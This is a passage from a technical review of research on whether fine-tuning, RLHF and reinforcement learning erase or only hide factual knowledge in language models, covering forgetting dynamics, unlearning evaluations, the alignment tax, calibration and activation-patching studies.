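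Fine-tuning on C produced ordinary forgetting, a slow and steady decline in recall of both A and B. Fine-tuning on B′ had little effect on B at first, but recall of A dropped to 12% in about 50 steps. It partly recovered as training continued on the same 500 people, then slowly declined again, reaching 29% after 1,200 steps. Palit and colleagues call the three phases collapse, recovery and erosion.

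This first network lacked the feedforward blocks (MLPs) that ordinary transformers have. In a version that included them, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93%, and then declined to 75%. This milder pattern is probably closer to what happens in real models.

The fine-tuning data didn't mention the people in A, and a model can't guess an arbitrary birthplace from more than a hundred possibilities, so the facts that returned must have been in the weights all along.

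### Why the old facts move together

To explain the pattern, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler system, an associative memory. It stores each fact as a *key* paired with a *value*. The key stands for the person and the attribute in question, and the value is the answer. The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is the same for all facts, and $e_i$ is a random vector that belongs to fact $i$ alone. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the keys are. In the biographies, questions about hometowns differ only in the name, so the shared wording corresponds to $\mu$ and the name to $e_i$.

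A first weight matrix $W_1$ turns each key $k_i$ into a hidden state, $h_i = W_1 k_i$. A normalization step rescales every hidden state to the same length, as the normalization layers in transformers do. A second matrix turns the rescaled state into one score per possible answer, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

Training on new facts changes $W_1$, which also moves the hidden states of the old facts. For an old fact $a$ and $n$ new facts $b$,

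$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b \cdot k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss for new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state, which points in the direction that makes the prediction worse, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average over all the new facts. The product $k_b \cdot k_a$ measures how much two keys overlap. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the individual parts of the keys contribute little and nearly every pair overlaps by about $\alpha$. The right-hand side is therefore the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed.

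How far the old facts disappear depends on whether the errors on the new facts cancel out. At the start, the model spreads its predictions for unfamiliar people over both halves of the answers. If all the correct new answers lie in the second half, every error pushes the model towards that half, and the push remains when the errors are averaged. If the new answers come from both halves, as in C, the pushes mostly cancel and only gradual forgetting remains. The same happens when the keys have too little in common, because $\alpha$ multiplies the whole effect.

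The shift is also fast. The features shared by all the new facts enter every hidden state with weight $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in most of the simulations, while the features specific to one new fact enter its hidden state with weight $1/n$, or less than 1% with the 128 new facts used. The model therefore learns that new answers come from the second half well before it learns which answer goes with which person, and recall of the old facts of A collapses in the meantime.

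Normalization reverses the shift. Because every hidden state must have the same length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual part, which identifies the fact. Early in fine-tuning this lowers the loss, since the individual parts of the new facts still point confidently to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, their individual parts point to the right answers and a large shared part only drowns them out. Gradient descent then shrinks it. If $s$ is the size of the shift and $\sigma$ the size of the individual parts, then up to a positive factor

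$$\frac{ds}{dt} \;\propto\; \sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{individual}}$$

Each $\gamma$ measures how strongly that part of the hidden state favours the correct new answer over the model's current prediction. The first $\gamma$ is positive only briefly, until the predictions have moved to the correct half. The second $\gamma$ starts negative, which makes the shift grow, and later turns positive, which makes it shrink. The old facts have the same shared part as the new ones, so they return as a side effect. Without normalization, the second term vanishes, and the collapse was then permanent in the simulations.

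Erosion comes from the small overlaps that the approximation leaves out. Each old key resembles some new keys slightly more than others, so its hidden state drifts towards their answers. When the simplified model got a fact from A wrong, it gave the most similar new key's answer twice as often as a random new key's. These individual changes have no counterpart to the second term above, so nothing counteracts them and they accumulate for as long as the new facts still produce errors. They also affect B, which the shift mostly spares because it favours B's half of the answers.

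### Subtracting the shift

To see how a shift can hide an answer, suppose a person in set A comes from Boston. Boston and Denver are in the first half of the possible answers, and Lisbon and Oslo are in the second.

| Logits | Boston | Denver | Lisbon | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Change common to all old facts | −1.0 | −1.0 | +4.0 | +3.5 |
| Change specific to this person | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
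| After fine-tuning | 4.7 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| After subtracting the common change | 5.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Before fine-tuning, softmax gives Boston a probability of 93%. Afterwards, Lisbon has 68% and Boston 17%, so the model would fail a test of recall. Boston is still well ahead of Denver, the only other answer in its half, and subtracting the common change brings Boston back to 89%. If further training changed the specific row to −2.0 for Boston and +1.5 for Denver, Denver would lead by 4.5 to 4.0 even after the subtraction. This would be erosion, which removing the common change would not reverse.

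The trained transformer behaved similarly. At the bottom of the collapse, it recalled only 12% of the facts of A, but it still ranked the correct answer first within the correct half for 86% of them. Palit and colleagues averaged the change in logits over all the old facts about one attribute and subtracted that average from each fact's logits. Recall of A then stayed almost perfect throughout the period of the collapse, and only the slow decline remained. In the transformer with MLPs, the subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

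The information that distinguishes one person from another must come from the fine-tuned model, even though computing the subtraction requires the logits from before fine-tuning. The subtraction applies a single correction per attribute to 2,000 people, so it can't supply each of them with a different birthplace.

### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

Because the biographies were designed to produce a shift and real knowledge is messier, Palit and colleagues ran a second test on the billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They tracked 422 real facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. The model recalled 87% of them before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it on new facts, either about invented people with randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, or about real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know.

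Real facts come in many phrasings, so there is no single set of logits to average. The researchers edited the weights instead. The change in a weight matrix is a sum of components that each write along a single direction. Without using any old facts, the researchers removed the largest component of the change in each of 112 matrices. As a control, they removed a random component of the same size.

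| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | Old facts after the edit | New facts recalled | New facts after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Random removal did not change recall of the old facts. The edit also made the model forget some of the new facts, so it might only have undone part of the fine-tuning. To check this, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with the unedited model at the earlier point in training when it recalled as many new facts. For real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. The unedited model never reached both 34% and 88% at the same point in training.

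Training alone restored much less of the old recall. With invented people, recall of the old facts had risen only from 28% to 38% by step 400. A larger set of invented people made the collapse deeper and longer. With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered and kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues suggest that this is because a product's name hints at its maker, as the name of a car model suggests a carmaker. The shared direction would then keep helping with the new facts, so training would not remove it. I think this explanation is plausible but not established, because the two kinds of new facts also differ in other ways and the results come from one small model.

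In the first 25 to 30 steps, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%. The model had initially failed on 54 facts, but for 47 of those it already ranked the right answer above every other possible answer, and failed only because it ranked some continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. All the facts it gained were among these 47. Fine-tuning had taught it to give an answer at that point in the sentence, which is the kind of change in format that LIMA describes.

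### Storage or fast relearning?

Many claims that a fact survived fine-tuning rely on retraining the model and seeing the fact return. But retraining may teach the fact again, and a network that has lost a fact might relearn it quickly because it still has the general mechanisms for handling facts of that kind. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that relearning speed has no reliable baseline. If a fact returns after 50 training steps, nobody can say whether that is fast enough to show that the model still had it before retraining.

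They avoided the problem by retraining on some facts and testing on others that can't be inferred from them. They applied this to Llama 3 8B after "unlearning", training meant to delete particular knowledge. For facts from pretraining, the retrained model scored at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. As a control, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays never exceeded 31.2% on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%.

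Zheng and colleagues' experiment is convincing because it has the same structure. Learning one invented person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so fast relearning can't explain 96% accuracy on people who were absent from the retraining data. Palit and colleagues' account may also explain why retraining on some facts helps the others. When they mixed 16 of 128 old facts into the simplified model's fine-tuning data, recall of the remaining old facts fell only to 50% at its lowest point, compared with 17% without the mixing, because the repeated facts counteracted the common shift. By the end of fine-tuning the gain was much smaller, from 54% to 62%, since repeating one fact does little to protect another from erosion.

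However, held-out facts are not always a safe test. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about fictitious authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the same collection rose significantly, even though the model predated the collection and so could not have stored the answers. The questions evidently contained patterns that helped the model choose correctly without knowing the facts. Zheng and colleagues required an exact answer, such as a full date, which is much harder to guess from such patterns, but a control model that was never trained on the facts is still the best safeguard.

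Recovery by prompt has a similar weakness. In Sun, Yang and colleagues' *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), models learned a series of language tasks and then failed on the early ones. One model, asked whether one sentence follows from another, replied "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a later task. The researchers searched for meaningless strings of tokens that, when added to the instructions, would restore the lost answers, and they recovered more than 90% of them. But they ran a separate search for each question, aiming for the correct answer or the start of reasoning that led to it. When a task has only two or three possible labels, a long enough search may find a string that produces the right one whether or not the model retains the skill.

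Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers recovered in one well-known test of this type. They also showed that a string can supply answers to a model. When they optimized a string on a copy of a model that had memorized a test's answers, it raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. A natural rewording that works for many questions at once, and was not optimized to produce the right answers, is therefore better evidence that the model still stores the facts than a string tailored to one question.

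Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that relearning speed can mislead in both directions. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, then on sequences that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but could still interpret them when they occurred earlier in a sequence. The models lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

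The researchers then retrained a model on the full grammar from different points and compared it with an untrained network. Soon after the rules had disappeared from its output, the model relearned the upper three levels much faster than the untrained network learned them. Much later, when its internal representations had decayed, it kept that advantage only at the top level. This difference supports relearning speed as a test for erasure, but relearning had already slowed while the representations were intact, because further training kept making the deleted rules less probable. The lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. These results come from a single run, but they are enough to show that slow relearning doesn't prove erasure.

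The objection doesn't apply to Palit and colleagues' two edits, because neither involves training on old facts. A failed recovery is still hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger note that a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network could prevent recovery in their test while leaving every fact stored.

Some forgetting is real, however. Luo and colleagues also trained a model on English and French and then on English alone, and it stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps. If French returned to the training data early enough, the model recovered it immediately, but after a longer period of English-only training, its ability to relearn French had dropped significantly. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that a model's limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, even when training continues to include old data.

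### From new facts to human preferences

All these experiments use supervised training on new facts, new tasks or a narrower range of text. None of them trains a model on human preferences, as RLHF and DPO do. Those methods could hide facts by the same mechanism, but only under certain conditions.

Preference training would have to push many unrelated hidden states in a common direction. This is plausible, because raters tend to reward the same qualities, such as caution or a friendly tone, whatever the topic. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as a shift of the hidden state along one direction, but the underlying equation is exact only for a choice between two next tokens, and longer responses don't reduce to a single direction. The shift would also have to favour something that competes with the correct answer, such as a hedge or an agreeable falsehood. A shift that only made answers more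 polite would not affect recall.

The changes specific to individual facts would have to stay small. RLHF may keep them small, since *InstructReplay* (2026) cites evidence that training on a model's own outputs, as RLHF does, causes less forgetting than supervised training on outside text. The KL penalty in RLHF gives less reason to expect this, because it restrains only outputs, whereas the penalty that preserved the deleted rules in Luo and colleagues' experiments pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values.

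In the same experiments, the time until a behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until its representation decayed was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make the behaviour last about ten times as long and the representation about a hundred times as long. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate could therefore leave a long period in which a model no longer outputs facts that it still stores.

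If preference training does hide facts this way, they probably wouldn't return on their own. In Palit and colleagues' account, the shift retreats once it stops helping with the new data. But a style that raters like keeps earning reward throughout training, so preference training resembles the experiment with real products, where recall never recovered without the edit. If so, a suitable change to the prompt or the weights should restore a tuned model's missing facts, but more preference training of the same kind should not. This is a guess by analogy, and it matters only if preference training lowers factual recall in the first place.

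## Factual recall after human feedback and reinforcement learning

Researchers call the abilities a model loses during RLHF its "alignment tax". OpenAI reported such losses for InstructGPT in 2022, but most of the tests had little to do with stored facts.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives these scores for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt:

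| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned model | RLHF model | RLHF model with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with counting and comparison (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

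To remedy the losses, OpenAI mixed in pretraining text, which worked better than strengthening the KL penalty. In the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the default didn't reverse the losses. This would make sense if the damage occurs on text unlike the tuning prompts, where the penalty has no direct effect.

SQuADv2 and DROP supply a passage that contains the answer, so a model can do well on them without remembering anything about the world. They also score an answer by the words it shares with a reference. If the reference is "25 to 44", the reply "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is correct but gets less than half the credit. Some of the alignment tax may therefore come from a change in how the model words its answers.

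Without worked examples, the instruction-tuned model scored 15.8 on DROP against GPT-3's 27.5, but with four examples the two were level, so instruction tuning evidently hadn't erased the skill. The RLHF model stayed well behind even with examples, which is compatible with any of the three possibilities. The success of adding pretraining text doesn't distinguish between them either, because the text was present throughout RLHF and could have prevented erasure or just kept the old prompts working.

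TruthfulQA, the test closest to factual knowledge, showed the opposite result. It asks about popular misconceptions, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 75% after RLHF. When the prompt told the RLHF model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 88% of its answers were true but only 38% were both true and informative. A model can withhold an answer under one prompt and give it under another without any change in what it knows.

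### GPT-4's exam scores and calibration

OpenAI repeated the comparison a year later with multiple-choice exam questions. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams fell from 72.5% to 66.2% in art history and from 91.4% to 86.2% in SAT maths, but rose from 51.7% to 63.3% in a chemistry olympiad paper. Each exam probably had few questions (the art history scores fit an 80-question paper, on which the drop would be five questions), so a change on any one of them is weak evidence.

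The flat average is good evidence against large-scale erasure. It is weaker evidence that the model can still access what it knows, since a model that can't produce a fact when asked may still recognize it in a list of options. Keeping the average flat may also have taken some effort. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, quote OpenAI as saying that RLHF degrades exam performance "without active effort", and add that OpenAI found RLHF can reduce calibration.

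A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares how well calibrated GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

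RLHF can damage calibration without affecting accuracy. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the first answer is right in 70% of such cases. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula for the RLHF optimum multiplies that answer's odds by $e^2$, which raises its probability to about 95%. The model still picks the same answer and is right 70% of the time, but it is now overconfident.

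Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, could correct a uniform exaggeration of this kind. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that even after scaling, the probabilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less well calibrated than the confidence the models stated when asked for a number or a phrase. The tuned models' answers therefore still carried information about their uncertainty that their probabilities no longer reflected well, which looks like a change in how the models express uncertainty. But the experiment didn't include base models, so it can't show that RLHF caused the mismatch.

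### How the tax grows, and what averaging weights does

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023; a different team from the one that wrote the URIAL prompt) followed the losses during training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In each of ten subsequent rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected responses.

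As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Scores on a group of commonsense and science questions first improved and then declined, so a before-and-after test could have shown either a gain or a loss depending on when training stopped. All the losses are relative to the instruction-tuned model, so they exclude any changes from instruction tuning itself.

The best remedy was surprisingly crude. They took the weights from before RLHF, $\theta_0$, and those from after it, $\theta$, and averaged them:

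$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

For a given reward, this method preserved more of the old abilities than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights and a larger KL penalty. It also beat OpenAI's remedy on two of the three groups of tests, even when that remedy used four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. A refined version uses different values of $\alpha$ for the lower, middle and upper layers. On Zephyr-7B, a model trained with DPO, this version raised the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The model's win rate against GPT-4's responses also rose, from 8.1% to 9.3%.

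Lin and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which each network relies on many weak features that sometimes fail. Two networks that use partly different features rarely fail on the same input, so their average is more reliable, provided the two tasks can share features. Tasks should share features mostly in the lower layers, which represent things like word meanings. Consistent with this, averaging only the lowest eight of the model's 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

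However, averaging cannot show whether RLHF erased information. It mixes in weights that still had the old abilities, so it could restore information that RLHF had completely removed.

### Looking up a medical code

Zhang and colleagues tested stored facts much more directly and found that reasoning models recall them better than instruction-tuned models from the same families. Many of their questions were about what codes in a medical classification stand for. For example, code 57.95 stands for replacement of an indwelling urinary catheter. The codes form a hierarchy, in which 55 to 59 are operations on the urinary system, 57 is operations on the bladder, and 57.9 is "other operations on bladder".

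Given four options for this code, DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model, chose a procedure for relieving pressure in the eye. It made the same choice when asked to add an explanation. The third prompt included instructions to recall the code's general category and structure before assessing each option. This time the model placed 57 in the bladder category and chose the catheter. DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model, went through the hierarchy without being told to.

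The table gives the percentage of medical codes that each model identified. In each pair, the instruction-tuned model is first and the reasoning model is second. Guessing would give 25%.

| Models | Answer only | Answer and explanation | Hierarchy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 54.1 / 77.8 | 63.2 / 79.0 | 71.7 / 79.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 / 90.5 | 73.4 / 91.5 | 87.5 / 91.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.2 / 64.1 | 54.8 / 65.6 | 63.1 / 58.0 |
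| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9 / 48.2 | 47.5 / 51.3 | 46.9 / 50.5 |

The hierarchy prompt cut the gap for DeepSeek from 23.7 points to 7.5. It reversed the gap for Qwen3-235B, but partly because the reasoning model did worse with the prompt.

The prompt contains no medical facts, so the instruction-tuned models must have stored at least some of what they failed to retrieve. It is less clear how much they stored, because the wrong options for 57.95 concern the eye, a joint and the heart. A model that knows only that 57 means the bladder can find the answer by elimination, without having stored the meaning of 57.95.

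Elimination can't explain the results on PopQA, a set of open-ended questions about mostly obscure people, places and works. The instruction-tuned Kimi-K2.5 gave two different wrong answers for the capital of Poni Province under the first two prompts. When the prompt instructed it to recall relevant facts first, its response placed the province in Burkina Faso and gave the correct answer, Gaoua. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.0% and R1 scored 51.3%, but both scored 56.9% with the step-by-step prompt.

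Only the Qwen2.5-32B comparison includes a base model. The base model identified 22% of the medical codes with the plain prompt, slightly below chance, and 40% with the hierarchy prompt, so format probably caused much of its initial failure. On PopQA, it scored 28.1%. The paper reports the instruction-tuned version's score as 25.2% in one place and 30.2% in another, so instruction tuning may have slightly lowered recall or slightly raised it. The reasoning version scored 38.6%, about 13 or 8 points above the instruction-tuned version, depending on which figure is correct.

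### Better search, or just longer answers?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches models to search the knowledge they already have. The most obvious alternative explanation is that reasoning models write more before they answer. Even under the "answer only" prompt, the reasoning models produced a hidden chain of thought before giving a short answer, while the instruction-tuned models answered immediately.

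The explanation prompt doesn't correct for this, because an instruction-tuned model that follows its template gives the answer first, so the explanation can't affect it. Only the hierarchy prompt makes the model write before it answers, so the benefit could come from the hierarchy or from the extra text. A prompt that asked for free reasoning before the answer would help to separate the two. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gekhman and colleagues attributes the benefit of reasoning for recall both to the additional computation that extra tokens allow and to related facts that the model generates along the way.

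Two results suggest that the length of a model's reasoning doesn't fully explain its recall. A version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning also writes long reasoning, yet with the plain prompt it identified only 37.5% of the medical codes, no more than the instruction-tuned version. The researchers examined 40 of its wrong answers and found that it usually wrote things like "wait" without really abandoning its first guess. The evidence is mixed, though, because they didn't report the same analysis for its correct answers, and the model beat the instruction-tuned version on PopQA.

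The other result comes from questions that require a longer search. Given two patent codes, the model must find the closest category that contains both. For A47L 5/24 and A47L 5/30, the answer is A47L 5/22, which is one step above the first code and two steps above the second, so the question has a depth of three. The researchers scored the path each model wrote on whether it named the right categories in the right order. At depth two, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than R1 (0.865 against 0.725). R1 was ahead from depth four, and by 0.107 at depth six. An advantage only on longer paths would be expected if R1 searched better, but longer paths also take more writing, and there were only 20 questions at each depth.

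The second rival explanation is that a reasoning model was trained on more medical codes. The developers haven't disclosed all their training data, so this can't be ruled out. The hierarchy prompt closes most of the gap without new data, which limits how much training data can explain, but the rest of the gap could easily be due to data.

### A controlled test of reinforcement learning

To hold the data fixed, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B themselves, starting from its instruction-tuned version. They used an open corpus to estimate how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear near each other in pretraining text. They trained the model on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared near each other, and tested it on 208 whose subject and answer appeared near each other more than 100 times. The model had failed every question in both sets three times. The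 sets also covered different kinds of fact. For example, the training set included directors and authors, while the test set included composers and capitals.

After reinforcement learning, the model answered 10.1% of the test questions, compared with 1.0% after supervised tuning on the same training questions. A larger Qwen3 model answered 7.1% after reinforcement learning and 0.6% after supervised tuning. The training data contained none of the tested facts, so the models can't have learned them from it.

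The researchers then varied the method to see which part of it mattered:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Test questions answered |
|---|---|
| Supervised tuning on the given answers | 1.0% |
| Tuning on the model's own correct responses, collected once | 2.4% |
| The same, with new responses collected throughout | 9.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on responses collected once | 3.4% |
| The same, with new responses once per pass through the data | 7.7% |
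| The same, with new responses before every update | 10.1% |

Repeated training on the model's newly generated attempts seems to matter most. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from its worse attempts, but this added almost no benefit when the attempts were newly generated.

This is the best evidence for the search explanation, but the effect is small and has other possible explanations. A score of 10.1% means 21 correct answers, and 25 of the test questions ask for an occupation, religion, sport or country, which a model could learn to guess well. The reward also gave full marks to any response that contained an accepted answer, which encourages a model to list several candidates. Giving credit only for a single final answer, and breaking down the results by type of question, would show how much of the gain is recall.

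The line between known and unknown facts is also blurry. Qwen's pretraining data isn't public, so the counts come from a different corpus. And the model must have answered some of the supposedly unseen training questions correctly, or it would have had no correct responses of its own to learn from. Finally, the experiment doesn't rule out response length as an explanation. Supervised tuning taught the model to answer directly, whereas reinforcement learning let it write up to 10,000 tokens. If it learned to think for longer, its access to stored facts would still have improved, but not necessarily because it searched for them better.

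### Questions change slightly more than statements

Zhang and colleagues also gave each Qwen2.5-32B model 100 questions about medical codes, and the same facts as statements, for example that code 87.15 stands for "contrast radiogram of sinus". At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal state at the last token and the base model's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction.

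| Version | Similarity to base model on questions | Similarity on statements |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.966 | 0.976 |
| Reasoning | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Trained on R1's reasoning | 0.808 | 0.892 |

They infer that post-training changes how a model processes a query and leaves the stored facts intact. This claim is much stronger than the results support. For the first two versions, the difference between questions and statements is only about 0.01. The statements also contain the answer, so a model could represent "contrast radiogram of sinus" as before even if it no longer linked those words to code 87.15. And a question ends where a tuned model is about to reply, so a change in its style of answering would show up there first. The comparison is consistent with intact storage, but the results would probably be similar if some facts had been erased.

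Other recent findings are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ma and Hewitt in which reinforcement learning on question answering improved recall on other factual benchmarks, and a 2025 paper by Phan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers could weaken general abilities and increase hallucination. These findings are compatible, since a model that makes more attempts to retrieve an answer may produce more correct facts and more false ones.

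## Comparing the internals of base and tuned models

Zhang and colleagues compared internal states and found that tuning changes them only a little, but the comparison doesn't show how the model uses those states. Researchers can learn more by altering the states and observing how the output changes. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on base and tuned versions of the same models to study how tuning affects the way they handle facts, truth and confidence.

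They mainly studied two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They compared each base model with its developer's fully tuned "Instruct" version and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT versions come from other groups, so they aren't earlier stages of the Instruct models.

### Finding where a model processes a fact

A transformer keeps an internal state for each token and updates it at every layer. Activation patching replaces one of these states with a state from a different run. Du and colleagues used pairs of statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four labelled examples, the model had to classify each statement as TRUE or FALSE.

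Du and colleagues saved the model's states from the true statement. They then ran the false statement again and replaced the state at one layer and one token with its counterpart from the true statement. They scored the effect by the log odds of TRUE against FALSE. A high score means the replaced state carried information the model uses to judge the fact. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the model processes the fact. They averaged the maps over 11 to 487 pairs per dataset. The datasets covered cities, comparisons of numbers, Spanish vocabulary and facts taken from the SFT models' own training data.

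In both base and tuned models, the influential states belonged to the subject, the object and the last token. After rescaling the maps to run from 0 to 1, the researchers found a correlation above 0.96 between the base and tuned maps in 27 of 28 comparisons.

Some of this agreement would probably occur between any two working transformers. Replacing the subject's state near the first layer is almost the same as changing the word, and the last token's state near the final layer nearly determines the output. The depth at which information moves from the subject to the last token is more informative. The rescaling also set the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the correlation mostly reflects agreement about a few strong positions. Even so, the largest difference at a single position reached 0.5 in some datasets. Maps from two separately trained models would be a useful baseline.

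The exception was the Mistral SFT model on negated statements about Spanish words, where the correlation was −0.08. Before any patching, this model gave false statements an average 78% probability of being TRUE, so a patch could change little. Du and colleagues reasonably set this result aside, but it shows that patching can locate a fact only if the model already judges it correctly. The maps therefore provide little evidence about facts that tuning might have erased.

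### Moving states between models

Du and colleagues also patched states from one version of a model into the other. States from the base model almost always shifted the tuned model's judgement of a false statement towards TRUE, but states from the tuned model often failed to do the same in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

Inserting the base model's states into the tuned model works, which shows that the tuned model can still use what the base model retrieved. But the inserted state may already contain the fact, so this result doesn't show that the tuned model would have retrieved it on its own.

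The failures in the other direction are harder to interpret. The tuned model's states might contain something new, or the same fact in a form the base model can't use. The patch might also push the base model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often do this. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. Such a state can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a pathway the model never normally uses and give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

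This is less of a worry for the maps within one model, because Du and colleagues replaced whole states with others that the same model had produced. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested patches of this kind in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. None of the successful patches relied on pushing later neurons outside their normal range. In models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of the cases that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that only combined normal values in unusual ways.

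Liu and Chen did not patch states between models, where the risk is greater. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used one possible check. It compared altered states with the natural variation at the same position and found them within that range. The same comparison could help show whether Du and colleagues' patches failed because they carried new representations or only because the states were unfamiliar to the base model.

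### A shared direction for truth

An internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, so one can treat it as a point in space and look for a direction along which some property varies. To find a direction for truth, Du and colleagues took the average state at the end of true statements and subtracted the average for false ones:

$$t = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}}$$

The directions from the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarity. The researchers ran two tests of whether the directions were also interchangeable. They classified new statements as true or false by how far each statement's state lay along $t$, and they added or subtracted $t$ while the model was judging a statement, to reverse its answer. For each test dataset, they computed the direction from the other five.

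The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own direction and with the base model's. The steering effect is the shift between TRUE and FALSE as a share of the largest possible shift.

| Statements about | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base direction | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
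| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the tuned model's own, and the Mistral base and Instruct models gave similar results. Du and colleagues dropped the Mistral SFT model from this experiment because it performed no better than guessing, so the study provides the least evidence about the model with the clearest signs of damage.

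The direction seems to come from pretraining. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained similar classifiers on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and they performed at or near chance. With the pretrained weights, they separated true from false statements perfectly.

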